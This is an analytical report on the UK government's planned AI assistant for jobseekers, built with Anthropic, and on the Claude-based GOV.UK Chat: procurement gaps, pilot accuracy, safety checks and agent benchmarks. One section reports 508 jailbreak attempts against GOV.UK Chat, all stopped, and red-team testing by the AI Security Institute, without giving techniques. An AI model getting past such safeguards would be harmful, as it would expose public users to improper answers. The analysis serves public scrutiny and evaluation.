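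The government could reduce these risks by setting rules for free pilots, such as publishing every agreement and sharing what it learns with all bidders for the next stage. Its first Digital Sourcing Strategy, due in March 2026, would have been a natural place for these rules. *Six months on, how is the digital roadmap progressing?* (Trendall, 2026) found in July that the strategy was still under review. The government had also decided to put its guidance on buying AI responsibly in an online hub instead of publishing it separately.

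### What remains unpublished

In March 2026, DSIT's procurement page for the assistant still listed only the market notice and the tender notice. It had no contract details notice, although the department had announced the winner in January and the pilot was under way. No such notice seems to have appeared since.

The number of bids and the names of any losing companies are also unknown. Anthropic's earlier relationship with DSIT would be less of a concern if it had outscored five leading AI companies than if it was the only serious bidder, in which case the open tender would have changed very little. DSIT had invited "suitable organisations", in the plural, but it has named only Anthropic and has not said whether it intended to appoint others.

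Neither side has published the agreement, so outsiders cannot check who owns the code, what Anthropic may do with what it learns, how many engineers it must provide, or what happens if it withdraws. The scores are not public either, nor is the tender pack, which gives the weight of each criterion. Revealing how many companies bid seems unlikely to cause commercial harm, though DSIT might reasonably keep a rival's technical proposal confidential.

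No reply to a freedom of information request about the tender appears to be public. A request could get useful information, since DSIT answered one about its memorandum with OpenAI. DSIT no longer exists, so anyone asking now might have to approach more than one department to find the records.

It is also unclear who pays for the computing. Developers of large language models normally charge by how much text the model reads and writes. The £0 estimate suggests that Anthropic covers this cost during the pilot, but GDS could be paying for access to Claude under a separate contract, perhaps through a cloud company. The bill may be trivial for a small trial, but techUK put the potential audience at more than 15 million people, and at that scale computing could become one of the service's main running costs. The government would have to estimate that cost before it could judge whether the assistant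 was worth keeping.

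## What the assistant is meant to do for a jobseeker

In January 2026 Anthropic said the assistant should give jobseekers career advice, help them into training, explain what support is available, direct them to the right service and remember earlier conversations. This description could fit a tool that only explains government web pages, or a more ambitious one that deals with the Jobcentre for its user.

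### Answering, tailoring and acting

Suppose a man who claims Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, asks whether he can take a college course. A tool that only answers questions would summarise the official guidance, much as it would for anyone else who asked. A tool that tailors its advice would first ask how many hours the course takes and whether he has children, then explain which rules seem to apply to him. A tool that acts could enrol him and report the change to the DWP.

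The software needs information about a person to tailor its advice. To act on their behalf, it also needs their permission and a connection to somebody else's computer system. Some features fall between advising and acting. For example, the software could fill in a form and leave the user to check and send it, which would complete most of the paperwork without changing any record.

Anthropic describes the assistant as an agentic system, but a product can fit that description without ever submitting a form. The Government Digital Service (GDS)'s *GOV.UK app*, a page of the government's digital roadmap, includes a plan for "agentic answers" in GOV.UK Chat by March 2027. The tool would work in several steps to write a fuller answer, and GDS could add other abilities later.

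### Which documents promised what

| Document | Information and advice | Actions for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum, February 2025 | Better online access to government information and services | None |
| Market notice, March 2025 | Personalised information and routing to services | "Action taking" and "end-to-end support" |
| Press release, 16 August 2025 | Custom career guidance, including help with education and apprenticeships | Filling in forms, completing applications, booking appointments |
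| Tender notice, 18 August 2025 | Tailored guidance for major life events | None named |
| DSIT's press release, January 2026 | Custom career advice and help getting a job | None named |
| Anthropic's announcement, January 2026 | Personalised advice, explanations, routing and memory | None named |

The government made its largest promises in a press release of 16 August 2025, *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home*. The release suggested that an agent could deal with dozens of agencies at once on a person's behalf, and said that such systems can "reliably complete basic admin tasks". But it also described the pilot as a way to find out whether the technology was reliable enough.

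DSIT described the project more modestly even before Anthropic was involved. Its tender notice, published two days after the press release, asked for help with a companion that would give "tailored guidance". techUK then told its members that the system "takes action", perhaps because it had seen the unpublished tender pack. The most likely explanation is that the press release described the service ministers eventually wanted and the notice described the first piece of work.

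On its roadmap page, the Government Digital Service (GDS) describes experiments with an assistant that might progress from giving answers to "completing tasks for you". In *GOV.UK app* (2026), a blog post marking the app's first year, GDS was still "exploring" how agents could help people complete tasks. There is no public evidence so far that the assistant has submitted or booked anything for a member of the public.

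### Who it is for, and where they would find it

DSIT's March 2025 notice gave an age range of 16 to 34. The later tender widened the audience to anyone entering or re-entering work, although the press release two days before the tender still emphasised young people. Anthropic kept the wider description in January. On paper, that includes a 50-year-old who has lost a job and a parent returning to work after several years at home.

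GDS then tested a much narrower use. According to its roadmap page, the first pilot explored how an assistant could help 16 to 24-year-olds consider careers and take a next step, such as applying for a job or an apprenticeship. GDS does not name Anthropic there, but this is very probably the pilot that Murray described to Parliament in March 2026, because the subject and date fit. A school leaver choosing a first career needs different advice from a laid-off warehouse manager with a mortgage, so good results with school leavers would be weak evidence that the assistant can help mid-career jobseekers.

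The January announcements left open whether people would use the assistant in the GOV.UK app, as the tender had planned, or on the website. *DSIT partners with Anthropic on AI assistant to help people navigate GOV.UK* (2026), by the health technology publication HTN, describes people returning to the website and picking up where they left off, but "website" seems to be HTN's own interpretation. The app seems more likely, because GDS now lists its agent experiments on the app's roadmap page.

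The choice between the app and the website affects who can use the assistant. GDS offers the app only in England and Wales, and Murray put its downloads at over 600,000 in July 2026, a small number compared with the website's audience. But an assistant that remembers people must be able to recognise them, and app users already sign in with GOV.UK One Login, whereas much of the website needs no account.

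### The five functions

Neither DSIT nor Anthropic has explained what data each function would use. The closest evidence is a series of undated posts by GOV.UK AI Studio, a design team at GDS, about its prototypes. Bartwicki's *Hello from GOV.UK AI Studio* describes the team's job as working out how people should deal with government through AI. The posts help show what each function would involve, but they don't mention Anthropic, and the assistant may work differently from the prototypes.

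To give career advice, the assistant would need to know a person's work history, qualifications, interests and limits, such as the hours they can work. It would have to match these to occupations and produce a few realistic options with the steps towards each. Rodger's *Design patterns for AI-guided service journeys* describes a prototype that does roughly this. An agent asks about the person's goals and constraints, then the system searches combined data from the National Careers Service, the King's Trust (a youth charity) and ONET (the US government's database of occupations). It uses the results to write career descriptions and a step-by-step plan.

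The prototype keeps this material in a vector database, which stores each piece of text as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts that have similar meanings. A search for "outdoor work with animals" could then find a description of a gamekeeper's job that contains none of those words. American data on what a job involves probably applies well enough to Britain, but information about British qualifications and training routes would have to come from other sources.

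AI Studio tried the prototype with 16 to 24-year-olds and reported "very positive" early signs. One participant said it felt completely personalised and gave practical next steps. Rodger doesn't say how many people took part or whether a careers adviser checked the plans, so the test is better evidence that some young people liked the advice than that the advice was good.

To help someone find training, the assistant would start from a chosen occupation and add the person's location, budget and free hours. It would need to rule out courses they can't join or afford and return a short list with dates, fees and entry requirements. Because courses fill up and dates change, it would need a regularly updated list from colleges and other providers as well as published guidance. Anthropic's phrase, "help people access training", could mean anything from suggesting a course to enrolling someone on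 it.

To explain which benefits or other help might be available, the assistant would need facts about the jobseeker's income, savings, health and family. At a minimum, it would connect to official guidance. To give exact amounts, it would also need a benefits calculator or the DWP's own records.

AI Studio has worked on how to collect such facts. In *Principles for using conversational and deterministic UI*, Newton-Dunn gives the example of someone who has hurt their leg, can't work and is worried about money. The agent begins in ordinary conversation and mentions that they might be eligible for Universal Credit. When it needs to know whether they have a fit note, the medical certificate for people unable to work, it shows "Yes" and "No" buttons. Ordinary software can check a button press against fixed rules, which avoids the risk of a language model misreading a rambling sentence. The buttons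 also show the person that the conversation has become more formal.

**Routing** means directing a person with a problem to the right service, which might be a web page, a phone number or a named office. To do this, the assistant would need an up-to-date map of what government offers and when each service applies. Kowalczyk's *Using agentic AI to curate tasks for users* describes a test agent with such a map, called a knowledge graph, which records how GOV.UK services relate to one another. The agent uses it to pick services based on what the user seems to be trying to do.

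Connecting an agent to each service separately would take a long time. In *Are service typologies the key to scaling agentic AI systems*, Dale sorted 75 government services into eight types, including applications, registers, appointment bookers and payment services. Dale proposes, as a theory to test, that designers could find one approach for all appointment bookers, for example, without reviewing each one. However, two services of the same type may run on very different computer systems.

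The assistant is meant to remember earlier conversations, and Anthropic promises that people won't have to start again each time they return. A language model doesn't remember users by itself, so other software has to save the conversation, or a summary of it, and give the relevant parts back to the model next time. That software also has to replace outdated facts, since someone unemployed in March may have a part-time job by June. Newton-Dunn shows one prototype with an account page where users can see and change saved details such as their employment and marital status.

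### How an agent of this kind is put together

GDS and Anthropic have not published the assistant's architecture. Agents of this kind generally combine a language model with written instructions, a search system, connections to other software, stored memory and a way to pass the user to a person.

The model receives each user message together with its instructions and any relevant notes from earlier. Separate software then allows or blocks any tool request the model makes, such as a lookup in a course list. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, says an agent may find different ways to reach the same goal, unlike traditional software, which typically solves a problem in a fixed way.

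The model can't change a government record unless the developers have given it a tool to do so. A guidance assistant and one that books appointments could therefore use the same version of Claude with different tools. Much of the government's difficulty in moving from advice to action would be in getting departments to open their systems and deciding what the agent may do with them.

Kowalczyk's *Actions, skills and modes* describes how AI Studio and the GOV.UK Chat team have arranged these parts in test environments. An "action" is a single operation, such as checking whether a car has passed its annual roadworthiness test. A "skill" is knowledge about a longer process and may call on several actions. A "mode" changes how the agent behaves. Someone thinking about having a first child might get an exploratory mode, and someone making decisions about retirement a more careful one with extra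 checks. A central agent chooses among them as the conversation develops. The designers decide which options the agent has, but they still have to test whether it chooses well.

AI Studio also wants a clear break between planning and acting. Downs, in *How might AI agents create space for planning before action?*, proposes that users build a plan they can change or abandon, then see what information they are about to share and swipe to confirm. In one mock-up, the planning conversation stays private on the user's phone. That would appeal to a benefit claimant who wants to ask about cutting their hours without putting the question on record. But it would be hard to do with Claude, which runs in data centres, because the conversation would have to be sent there from the phone.

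The last part is the handover to a department. *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (Government Digital Service, 2025) describes early work on passing GOV.UK Chat users to a department's customer support or digital service. A basic handover would give the user a phone number. A better one would include a summary of the conversation so the user didn't have to repeat everything, but the department would need a system that could receive it.

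### An illustrative case: returning to work after four years

In this invented example, a 36-year-old woman in Leeds left an accounts job four years ago and now claims Universal Credit. She tells the assistant that she has been a carer since then, wants to retrain, and is afraid of losing her benefit. She would have been too old for the group DSIT proposed in March 2025. She fits the January 2026 description but is outside the age group for GDS's first pilot.

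The assistant's first job is to find out what she means by "caring". The support for bringing up her son is different from what she might get for looking after a disabled relative, so an immediate answer could explain the wrong benefit. In *'Active listening' for chat interfaces*, Kowalczyk studied 200 real questions and answers from a system connected to GOV.UK content and concluded that answering straight away often isn't best. His suggestions included asking a clarifying question first and working out the larger goal behind a request.

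She replies that she has been looking after her son, who has just started school. She liked working with figures, needs to finish by three o'clock and doesn't drive. The assistant suggests payroll work, bookkeeping and a job in a school office, and explains how useful her old experience still is for each. This is well within the career advice that DSIT and Anthropic have promised.

She chooses payroll and asks how to train. The assistant could look for a part-time course near a bus route. It might also mention a sector-based work academy. The employment minister, Andrew Western, explained in UK Parliament's *Unemployment* (2026) that this government scheme combines training with a work placement for people changing career. To recommend a particular place, the assistant would need data on what is running in Leeds this month. The published plans include helping her get into training, but they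 don't mention a source of course data and include no commitment to enrol her.

Her question about losing Universal Credit is the hardest. The assistant can explain the general rules on studying while claiming, and with a few more facts it can say which ones probably matter to her. But the commitments she made in return for her benefit are in the DWP's records, and neither January announcement gives the assistant access to them. GDS plans to work with the DWP to let people manage benefits through the app, but it hasn't connected that feature to the assistant. Without the records, a careful assistant would tell her that it can't see her claim and help her write down questions for her work coach.

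It would then direct her to the Jobcentre, where her work coach can discuss whether the course fits her obligations. The assistant has no announced power to change those obligations. Under the August 2025 vision, the agent might also have booked the appointment and filled in the course application. The January texts don't include either task, so she would probably have to do both herself, perhaps with a link to each form.

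Three weeks later she comes back and says her work coach has approved the course. If the memory works as Anthropic describes, the assistant still has her plan, and she can move on to childcare or her CV. She should also be able to delete what it has stored. If she had found a job in the meantime, the assistant would have no record of it unless she told it or GDS had connected it to tax or benefit records.

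The assistant could give a jobseeker a good plan and a list of questions without changing anything in a government system. That might still be useful to someone who didn't know where to start. But the jobseeker would still have to fill in the forms and make the appointments, so it would save her much less time than the August 2025 press release implied.

### Moving home and other life events

The government gave moving home as an example of a later use for the technology. The assistant would help people who move mostly by changing their address for them, since they usually know they have to do this and mainly want to avoid doing it many times.

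AI Studio has used house moves in its experiments. In Kowalczyk's post on curating tasks, someone who asks to update a driving licence gets that task first and related ones afterwards. Someone who has moved and doesn't know what to do might first get help changing their address across government, then with council tax and voter registration. In *How might AI agents make work visible?*, Downs imagines an agent that notices nobody has booked a survey of the new house and offers to arrange one before the delay causes trouble.

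A death in the family is more complicated. One of Kowalczyk's mock-ups has 11 tasks, several of which can't start until someone has registered the death. Showing a grieving person the whole list could overwhelm them, but hiding the later tasks makes it harder to plan. The team hasn't settled on an answer. It has also sketched conversations about having a child, starting a business and retiring.

These are designs and tests, and Kowalczyk notes that some of the services they include don't yet exist across government. In December 2025 GDS was looking into simple transactions through GOV.UK Chat, inspired by Ukraine's government assistant, Diia.AI. By July 2026 GDS was preparing to let app users view their driver and vehicle records. It is much easier to let people view a record safely than to let them change one. A house move would also involve doctors' surgeries and local councils, which GDS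 does not run.

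## GOV.UK Chat, the government's existing assistant built on Claude

GOV.UK Chat, now available to anyone with the GOV.UK app, is the source of the best public measurements of a Claude-based assistant on GOV.UK. But GDS ran the larger of the assistant's two public pilots on OpenAI's models, so only about a tenth of the 26,000 questions across both went to Claude.

### From OpenAI's models to Claude

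The Government Digital Service (GDS) built the first prototype of GOV.UK Chat in July 2023 and tested it with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. After three rounds of testing inside government and one with a dozen users, GDS invited 1,000 people to try the tool. Nearly 70% of the 157 people in a follow-up survey found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied, according to GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024).

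The prototype's answers weren't accurate enough for GOV.UK. It searched whole pages, and sometimes it couldn't answer because the right page was too long for the model to process. In a few cases it invented information, mostly after an ambiguous or inappropriate question. Some users dismissed the risk of error because they trusted GOV.UK.

The first large public pilot began in November 2024. The Government Digital Service (GDS) linked to the tool from selected business pages of the website and let people in from a waiting list (GDS, *We’re running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat*, 2024). This version used OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. While developing it, GDS asked specialists at HMRC, the tax authority, to score its answers.

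By mid-July 2025 the developers were using Claude to write the answers. A technical note from that month, *Use Anthropic SDK for Anthropic models* (2025), shows they accessed Claude through Bedrock, an Amazon service that offers models from several companies. Claude was therefore already part of GDS's chat tool when DSIT invited bids for the jobseekers' assistant in August.

The second pilot, in October 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4, according to *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat*, the Government Digital Service (GDS) technical record of the tool. Amazon hosts the model in an account that GDS controls, and Anthropic can't see the questions. Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025, so a newer model would probably do better. GDS designed the system to accept upgrades but doesn't appear to have published which version of Claude app users get now.

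### How GOV.UK Chat answers a question

GOV.UK Chat uses retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches for relevant text and passes it to the language model with the user's question, and the model writes an answer from that text. GDS hasn't trained Claude on government guidance, so a good answer depends heavily on finding the right page.

GOV.UK Chat searches a collection of GOV.UK pages prepared in advance. The site has more than 700,000 pages, but GDS excludes document types that are likely to contain personal data or are unsuitable for a chatbot. That left about 100,000 pages in October 2025. The software splits these at their headings into roughly 700,000 passages, and an Amazon model called Titan prepares the passages to be searched by meaning, as in AI Studio's careers prototype. When a department publishes or changes a page, the system updates the collection.

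When a jobseeker types a question such as "Can I do a college course while I'm on Universal Credit?", the software first checks it for phone numbers, email addresses and bank card numbers, and rejects the question if it finds one. This check looks only for recognisable formats, so it probably wouldn't stop a sentence about the user's depression. Another filter blocks inappropriate questions before the model tries to answer them.

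In the next stage, routing, a language model classifies the user's message. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that the model picks from a fixed set of responses, with different ones for a greeting, a request for advice and a question about guidance. The college question would go to the search. "Should I go to college or keep looking for work?" would probably count as a request for advice, and the tool would try to point the user somewhere helpful without recommending either.

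If a question is ambiguous, the tool can ask for clarification. GDS added this after the web pilot, in which some people got no answer because of how they phrased their question. Someone who asks "Can I get help with childcare?" might need to say whether they are working or studying before the tool can find the right rules.

After the search finds passages close in meaning to the question, the software adjusts their ranking based on each document's type and age. Without this step, an old announcement could outrank current guidance because its wording was closer to the question.

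Claude receives the best passages along with a description of each page and the headings above the passage. The headings help show who a sentence such as "You must tell us within 14 days" applies to. GDS instructs Claude to use only this material, write in GOV.UK's style and cite its sources. If the guidance covers only part of the question, Claude gives a partial answer and directs the user to the nearest relevant page.

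Before the user sees the answer, another language model checks its tone and quality and looks for personal data or anything that amounts to advice. If the answer fails, the system withholds it. If it passes, the user sees it with links to the pages it is based on.

These checks take time. An answer took 10.7 seconds on average, and GDS has considered showing the first words while Claude is still writing the rest. That would require redesigning some of the checks, presumably because the final one examines a complete answer. GDS tested four answer speeds with 144 people and found that they were more satisfied with faster answers but accepted the existing speed.

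### The pilots

| | Prototype test, 2023 | Web pilot, from November 2024 | App pilot, October 2025 | First seven weeks in the app, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude, version not given |
| Users | 1,000 invited | 10,136 | 641 | More than 7,800 |
| Questions | Not published | 23,838 | 2,670 | More than 15,000 |
| Questions per user | Not published | 2.4 | 4.2 | About 1.9 |
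| Survey responses | 157 | 576 | 45 | Not published |

For the web pilot, GDS ran 99 remote sessions in which each participant tried five timed tasks, and asked 15 people to keep a diary of their use for a week. Staff scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand and traced 4,764 user journeys to see where people went.

The app pilot was much smaller. GDS planned for up to 2,000 users over four weeks and got 641. All of them had iPhones, because GDS distributed the test version through Apple's TestFlight system. People who volunteer to test a government app are probably more comfortable with technology than the average benefit claimant. GDS watched only 12 people use this version, but it reviewed the answers to 1,338 "in-scope" questions (those that GOV.UK guidance can answer).

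After the two pilots, the Government Digital Service (GDS) reported in March 2026 that accuracy had risen from 76% in its earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics. It credited its data scientists and better AI models. Because GDS changed the search, the instructions and the model over the same period, nobody outside GDS can tell how much of the gain came from switching to Claude.

### What the accuracy figure means

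GDS used subject specialists and automated tools to assess the answers, and counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards of published GOV.UK content. GDS says the answers that failed often covered only part of the question. An answer that correctly explained a benefit but omitted one exception could therefore count as inaccurate, so the 90% figure is more impressive than it first looks.

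GDS also reported that the tool answers 88% of in-scope questions. It hasn't published how the two percentages relate, but the 90% accuracy figure very likely covers only questions that got an answer. If GDS had counted unanswered questions as failures in the same sample, accuracy couldn't have been higher than 88%.

On that reading, about 79 out of every 100 in-scope questions would get an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90), nine would get an inaccurate or incomplete one, and 12 would get none. This is an inference from GDS's figures, and it assumes that both figures describe the same kind of question. The inaccurate or incomplete answers are more worrying than the missing ones, because a person who gets no answer at least knows to look elsewhere.

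The share of accurate answers may be lower across all the questions people asked. GDS reviewed 1,338 in-scope questions from an app pilot that received 2,670 in total. If those were all the in-scope questions, half of what people asked was outside the tool's scope, and only about 40% of all questions got an accurate answer. But the 1,338 may be only a sample of the in-scope questions, and the true figure could then be much higher.

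Omissions can be as harmful as false statements. GDS's data scientists assess completeness separately from factual accuracy, and check whether answers are consistent and keep to the retrieved text. GDS has not published separate scores for these measures, so it's unclear how many of the inaccurate answers were only incomplete and how many would have led someone to do the wrong thing.

### What users thought of it

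GDS reported that 73% of app users in a follow-up survey found the tool useful and 64% were satisfied. These figures almost certainly come from the only survey GDS lists for the app pilot, which had 45 responses. GDS doesn't give the counts, but the percentages match 33 and 29 people out of 45.

For a share *p* of *n* responses, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For usefulness, 33 out of 45 gives a margin of about 13 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 86%. The margin for satisfaction is slightly wider. The formula is also meant for random samples, but GDS analysed responses from 7% of pilot users, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply.

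The 2023 prototype scored nearly 70% for usefulness and just under 65% for satisfaction. The surveys therefore don't show that people liked the Claude version better than the GPT-3.5 one, even though GDS measured a large rise in accuracy. Users might not notice the improvement, since a wrong answer can look as good as a right one. Their expectations of AI may also have risen. The 576 survey responses from the web pilot would give a far more precise estimate, but GDS's March 2026 findings don't include a usefulness or satisfaction score from them.

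It is also hard to say how much GOV.UK Chat improves on what people already had. GDS made no direct comparison with the site's search box in 2023. After the web pilot, GDS described the tool in its technical record as faster and easier than browsing, but only "comparable to using GOV.UK Search". Users found it a better starting point for exploring a subject, because it can combine several pages in one answer. This seems the most convincing argument for the tool, especially when someone doesn't know the name of the benefit they need.

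### Comparison with ChatGPT and other assistants

GDS says GOV.UK Chat scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on questions about government. It hasn't named the assistants or published the test.

The nearest public comparison is *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), a project led by the Open Data Institute, a British research organisation. The researchers used a language model to write 22,066 questions and reference answers from GOV.UK pages, then tested 11 general-purpose models on part of the set. Software split each reply into separate claims, and another model checked whether the reference answer supported them. The final score, from 0 to 1, combined the share of supported claims with how much of the expected information the reply covered.

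Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had the highest average, at 0.87. The newest ChatGPT model in the test averaged 0.81 but had a higher median than Claude, so it did very well on most questions and badly on a minority. Claude's replies contained on average nearly 17 more claims than the reference answers, which gives a person much more to check.

The benchmark didn't include GOV.UK Chat, and its score of 0.87 isn't comparable with GDS's 90% accuracy rate because the two measure different things. With basic instructions, none of the 11 models tested declined more than 1.4% of questions, while GOV.UK Chat leaves about 12% of in-scope questions unanswered. GDS has accepted a tool that is less helpful on some questions in return for fewer misleading answers, which seems the right choice for a government service.

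### The 508 attempts to break it

Across the two pilots, GDS counted 508 attempts to "jailbreak" the tool, or trick it into an improper or harmful answer, and reported that the safeguards stopped all of them. GDS also had the AI Security Institute test the system before release.

No failures in 508 attempts is a good result, but it doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If future attempts resemble past ones, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit at three divided by the number of attempts, or about 0.6%. They may not, because a determined attacker learns from what others have tried. The 508 attempts cover both OpenAI's models and Claude. If people made attempts at the same rate in each pilot, only about 50 were against Claude.

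GDS could count only the attempts it noticed, too. It accepts in its technical record that neither the Institute's work nor a separate security check could guarantee that every future attempt would fail.

### Choosing Claude, and two questions in the Lords

In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked which other suppliers the government had considered before choosing Claude, and what assessment it had made of contracting British AI developers. Lloyd, answering for the government, said GDS had considered models from several suppliers. She said only that the government "continues to engage" with British developers and was open to collaboration. She didn't mention an assessment or name a British model that GDS had tested.

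Sam Dub, the tool's lead product manager, was more specific in a reply to a reader of the March 2026 findings. He said his team had tested various models, including open-source ones, and had chosen the one that gave the most accurate answers within an acceptable time. GDS hasn't published the scores, so outsiders can't see by how much Claude beat the other models.

Lloyd also told the Lords that civil servants were developing GOV.UK Chat "entirely within" GDS. According to the technical record from the same month, Anthropic discussed GDS's plans, suggested approaches and provided engineering support. Both accounts can be true if Anthropic's engineers advised and civil servants wrote the software, but Lloyd's answer left out Anthropic's help, which was an important part of the relationship. GDS listed the procurement procedure as "Anthropic Joint Innovation Vehicle" without explaining the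 term. The tool's developers had evidently worked with Anthropic's staff before DSIT announced the jobseekers' project.

In the other question, a peer asked what assessment the government had made of the legal and ethical issues raised by Anthropic's use of copyrighted works to train Claude. Lloyd replied that GDS recognised the importance of such considerations, then repeated most of her answer about suppliers. Copyright wasn't among the criteria she gave for choosing a model, and she didn't describe any assessment of it. GDS may have considered the issue privately, but her answer gives no reason to think it influenced the choice.

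### Release in the app

The Government Digital Service (GDS) made GOV.UK Chat available in the app on 26 March 2026 without publicity, and officially launched it on 14 May. In those seven weeks, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions, and its performance matched that of the recent pilot, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). People asked most about tax, driving and transport, and benefits.

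That is about 300 questions a day. In its press release, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, the government compared the tool with call centres that take around 100,000 calls a day, and cited unidentified research suggesting it could answer up to half of callers' questions. A quiet launch could not have changed call volumes much, but even a heavily used tool might not halve them, because many people phone about their own case. The government has not yet reported any effect on calls.

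The best outside check came from LITRG, a group that explains tax to people on low incomes. In May 2026 it asked the tool a series of common tax questions and described the results in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). The tool gave a full and correct answer about whether £5,000 of bank interest meant filing a tax return. But when asked about giving a house to a sister, it replied that no capital gains tax would be due. Tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver could face a large bill.

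Another answer was right only for some people. LITRG asked whether someone with a £33,000 pension would have to repay their winter fuel payment, and the tool began with a plain "No". The rule depends on total income, and other earnings could take the person over the £35,000 limit. Further down, the tool suggested checking this, but a worried pensioner might have stopped reading by then.

LITRG thought accuracy on tax was below the 90% GDS had reported for all subjects. It acknowledged that its sample was much smaller, and it didn't publish a score. Its test is still valuable because tax is one of the subjects people ask about most, and the testers, unlike most users, knew it well enough to spot a plausible mistake.

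GDS has known since the first prototype that some users trust the tool too much. After it rewrote its warnings in 2024, just under 80% of research participants understood that the tool could be wrong, which left about one in five who didn't (Government Digital Service, 2024). The share who understood was much higher than before, though GDS had also changed how it asked the question.

GDS shortened the warnings for the app. New users see three screens, which explain what the tool is for, that it can make mistakes and how GDS uses their conversations. *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that people told GDS the tool felt more capable than they expected of a government chatbot. That impression may make users less inclined to check the answers. GDS doesn't appear to have published a new figure for how many app users understand the risk.

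The tool isn't yet on the public website, although departments can test a web version. GDS still calls it experimental. In August 2026, GDS was working on ways to help people ask their first question, particularly those who had hardly used AI. It has not published new accuracy or satisfaction figures since the launch.

### What does not carry over to the jobseekers' assistant

The biggest difference between the two assistants is that GDS designed GOV.UK Chat not to give advice, whereas career advice is the first thing DSIT and Anthropic promised from the jobseekers' assistant. GOV.UK Chat's routing stage identifies requests for advice, and its final check looks for any advice in the answer. The jobseekers' assistant's developers would have to remove or rewrite some of the safeguards that GDS has tested most thoroughly.

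They would also need another way to measure quality. An assessor can compare an answer about Universal Credit with the official page, but GOV.UK has no page on whether a particular 19-year-old should train as an electrician, and two good careers advisers might disagree.

GOV.UK Chat has almost no information about the person using it. It can't access a user's Universal Credit account or passport application details, according to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat: privacy notice*. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat: terms and conditions* (2025) also requires users to agree not to enter personal data. Users therefore have to apply the general rules to their own circumstances, and the winter fuel answer could go wrong at that step. An assistant with access to a person's full income might avoid that mistake, but it would make a different one if its information was out of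 date.

The tool has a limited memory. It uses earlier messages in a chat to interpret new ones, and people can return to a conversation later. They can clear the history from their phone, although GDS keeps a copy on its servers for 12 months. But the tool keeps no record of a user's case, such as which courses they have applied for or what they agreed with a work coach. The pilots therefore didn't test whether Claude can keep a plan up to date as someone's situation changes.

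They also did not test whether it can safely act on a user's behalf, because GOV.UK Chat can't book an appointment or submit a form. An agent that does such tasks could carry an error from one step into the next.

Some people in the pilots wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their personal information. Readers commenting on GDS's blog posts about the tool have also asked for help with their own cases. One asked staff to check a visa application. Another wanted an appointment, apparently with a Jobcentre, and GDS replied with a link to the Jobcentre contact page.

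## Wrong advice, personal data and responsibility

GOV.UK Chat gives general answers, about nine in ten of which are accurate, and leaves users to work out whether a rule applies to them. The jobseekers' assistant would work out more of this for them, and claimants would find it harder to check its tailored advice against an official page. Tailored help also takes more steps, any of which can go wrong.

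### How errors add up

Suppose an assistant has to establish a claimant's circumstances, find the relevant benefit rule, apply it to her, choose a suitable course and direct her to the right office. If each step succeeds 90% of the time and the steps are independent, the chance that all five succeed is 0.9⁵, or 59%. At 98% per step, the chance is 0.98⁵, or 90%.

| Success rate of each step | All of 3 steps | All of 5 steps | All of 10 steps |
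|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 98% | 94% | 90% | 82% |
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |

These rates are only illustrations, since nobody has published step-by-step figures for the assistant.

In practice, a mistake in one step often changes the chance of a mistake in another, so the steps aren't independent. An assistant that wrongly decides at the start that someone is a full-time student will probably also look up the wrong rule and suggest the wrong course. Mistakes then cluster in the same conversations, leaving more of the others free of them. With five steps that are each right 90% of the time, the share of faultless conversations could be as high as 90%, if all the mistakes fell on the same tenth of users, or as low as 50%, if no user suffered more than one. Even at 90% there could be a serious problem, because the assistant would fail the remaining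 tenth at every step, and they might be the people with the most complicated lives.

The 59% figure holds even if the steps are not independent, as long as the 90% success rate for each step is measured only in conversations where every earlier step went right. Developers who want to predict the reliability of a whole task should therefore measure each step's success rate this way or test the whole task.

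If a person checks a step that succeeds 90% of the time and corrects four out of five mistakes, the step's success rate rises to 98% (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.80). Doing the same at all five steps would raise the success rate for the whole task from 59% to 90%.

But how well a check works depends on who does it. A user who has to confirm her new address will notice a wrong house number, but she is much less likely to notice a wrong rule about studying on Universal Credit, because she asked the question to find out the rule. A work coach might catch it, but having work coaches check every conversation would use up much of the time the assistant could save. It would make more sense to reserve human checks for advice that could cost someone money or that is hard to reverse.

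### Tests of customer-service agents

The τ-bench family of tests is the closest thing to a public measure of how well agents handle this sort of work. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a language model plays a customer who wants something done, such as exchanging an order, and the agent must help while following the company's written policy. According to *CAST* (2026), the retail version has 115 tasks, a database of 1,000 orders and 15 software tools, seven of which can change a record. To pass a task, the agent must leave the database in exactly the right state and give the customer all the information the task requires.

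A newer version, τ²-bench, adds telephone troubleshooting. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes these tasks as ones in which both the customer and the agent can use tools. The agent therefore has to talk the customer through steps it can't carry out itself. These tasks are closer than the shopping tasks to what the jobseekers' assistant will do, because most of the assistant's announced functions are also guidance.

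Yao and colleagues wanted to measure consistency as well as average success, so they introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all *k* attempts at the same task. If it succeeds *c* times in *n* attempts, the estimate for that task is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. The score is the average over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in six out of eight attempts has a 75% success rate, but only 15 of the 70 groups of four attempts contain no failure, so its pass^4 is 21%.

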